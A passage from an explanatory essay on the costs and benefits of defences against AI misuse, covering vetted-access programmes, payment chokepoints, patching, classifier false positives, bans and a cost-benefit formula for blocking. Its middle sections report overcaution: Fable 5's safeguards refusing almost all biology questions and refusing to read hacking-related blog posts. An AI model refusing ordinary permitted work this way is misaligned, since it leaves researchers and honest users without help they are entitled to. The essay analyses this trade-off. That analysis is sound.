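Stealing a vetted user's account may be easier, so the programmes also impose security rules on their members. Defense members must replace, at least every seven days, the keys that give software access to Claude, which limits how long a stolen key works. Anthropic will ban long-lived keys at this level from December 15. Individuals in OpenAI's programme, which is now called Daybreak and is also divided into levels, have needed a hardware-backed passkey since September 1, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed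 passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Every new member adds a possible leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one leak would be 33% with 40 organisations and 87% with 200. The developer can close the account involved, so one leak doesn't put the model on the open market, but it may be enough for a state with a single target.

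### Payments and software repair

Action on payments reduces what an attack earns, and faster software patching reduces the number of targets it can reach, so both work whichever model the attacker uses.

The best evidence on payments comes from researchers who placed 120 orders around 2010 with shops that advertised through spam. They obtained transaction details for 76 orders, which had gone through 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The shops could replace almost everything except their bank quickly and cheaply. A web address could cost less than $1 and hosting $30 a month, but the researchers found nobody who would open a new account for card payments in under five days.

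The researchers kept placing orders for four months. Many shops changed banks, but nearly all moved to another bank on the same short list, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that US card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Issuers could update the list with a few test purchases, faster than the shops could open new accounts.

In the worked example, the phisher and the extortionist both break even if the gain per victim falls by 68%, so action on payments could stop both. However, the spam shops sold goods to willing customers who paid by card. A phisher who uses money mules, or an extortionist who demands cryptocurrency, doesn't depend on the banks that handled those card payments, so defenders would first have to find the bottleneck in that attacker's payments. Action on payments doesn't affect someone who attacks for revenge or ideology.

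Fixing known flaws faster reduces the share of targets an attack works on. If an attacker scans 10,000 organisations and 5% still have a known flaw, halving that share protects 250 of the 500 vulnerable organisations from both criminals and states. The NCSC found that the AI-assisted attackers of autumn 2026 exploited only known weaknesses, so installing updates promptly would have stopped much of what they did.

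Developers can use their models to help with the repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits, mainly for securing open-source software. That is $3,500 for each of the 10,000 serious flaws that Mythos Preview users had found by June. The credits pay for model use, but maintainers still have to find time to check and release each fix.

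### What honest users pay

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless for every harmful one.

Defences also burden some users more than others. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average when it launched in June. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model blocked almost all biology questions at first. Security specialists had similar trouble. SC Media quoted an IBM researcher who complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it seemed related to hacking.

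Anthropic later reduced the biology blocks by about 85% and the interruptions from its cyber safeguards by about 60% per session. It reduced the cyber interruptions partly by letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws while still blocking it from writing code to exploit them. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people can find and report ordinary flaws. When a request is blocked, a weaker Claude model answers it, so the user usually loses some quality rather than the whole answer.

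Some researchers still lack full access. In August, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models and had enrolled only the first participants in a programme for vetted life scientists. Independent cybersecurity testers can get only the lowest level of vetted access, and safeguards may block permitted work even for approved users.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data. It has also developed a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects confidential work but may make it harder to connect suspicious requests from different customers.

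Bans also affect innocent people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in nine of those appealed. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some people open a new account or give up instead of appealing.

These costs can outweigh the benefit when the misuse does little harm. Blocking is worthwhile if

s·D > w·v

where D is the average harm a harmful request would cause, s the share of blocked attackers who can't get the same help elsewhere, w the number of honest requests blocked for each harmful one, and v the cost of each wrong block. If w is 53 and each wrong block costs $1, stopping one harmful request costs honest users $53. A phishing email in the worked example causes an average loss of 20 cents, and s is close to zero because open-weight models write such emails well. A strict filter on emails would therefore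 do far more harm than good, and action on payments is a better use of effort.

The calculation changes for catastrophic misuse. Suppose one dangerous biology request in a million leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so D is $10,000. Even if 90% of blocked attackers find help elsewhere, each block prevents $1,000 of expected harm, enough to justify 1,000 wrong blocks at $1 each. Anthropic gives a similar reason for Fable 5's broad biology filter. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the model could give attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. It also argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

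This reply depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and a wrong block may cost much more than $1. If it costs a drug researcher $50, the same filter is worthwhile only if it blocks fewer than 20 honest requests for each harmful one. A developer can reduce that loss by giving vetted researchers access, if a small university laboratory can pass the checks as easily as a large drug company.
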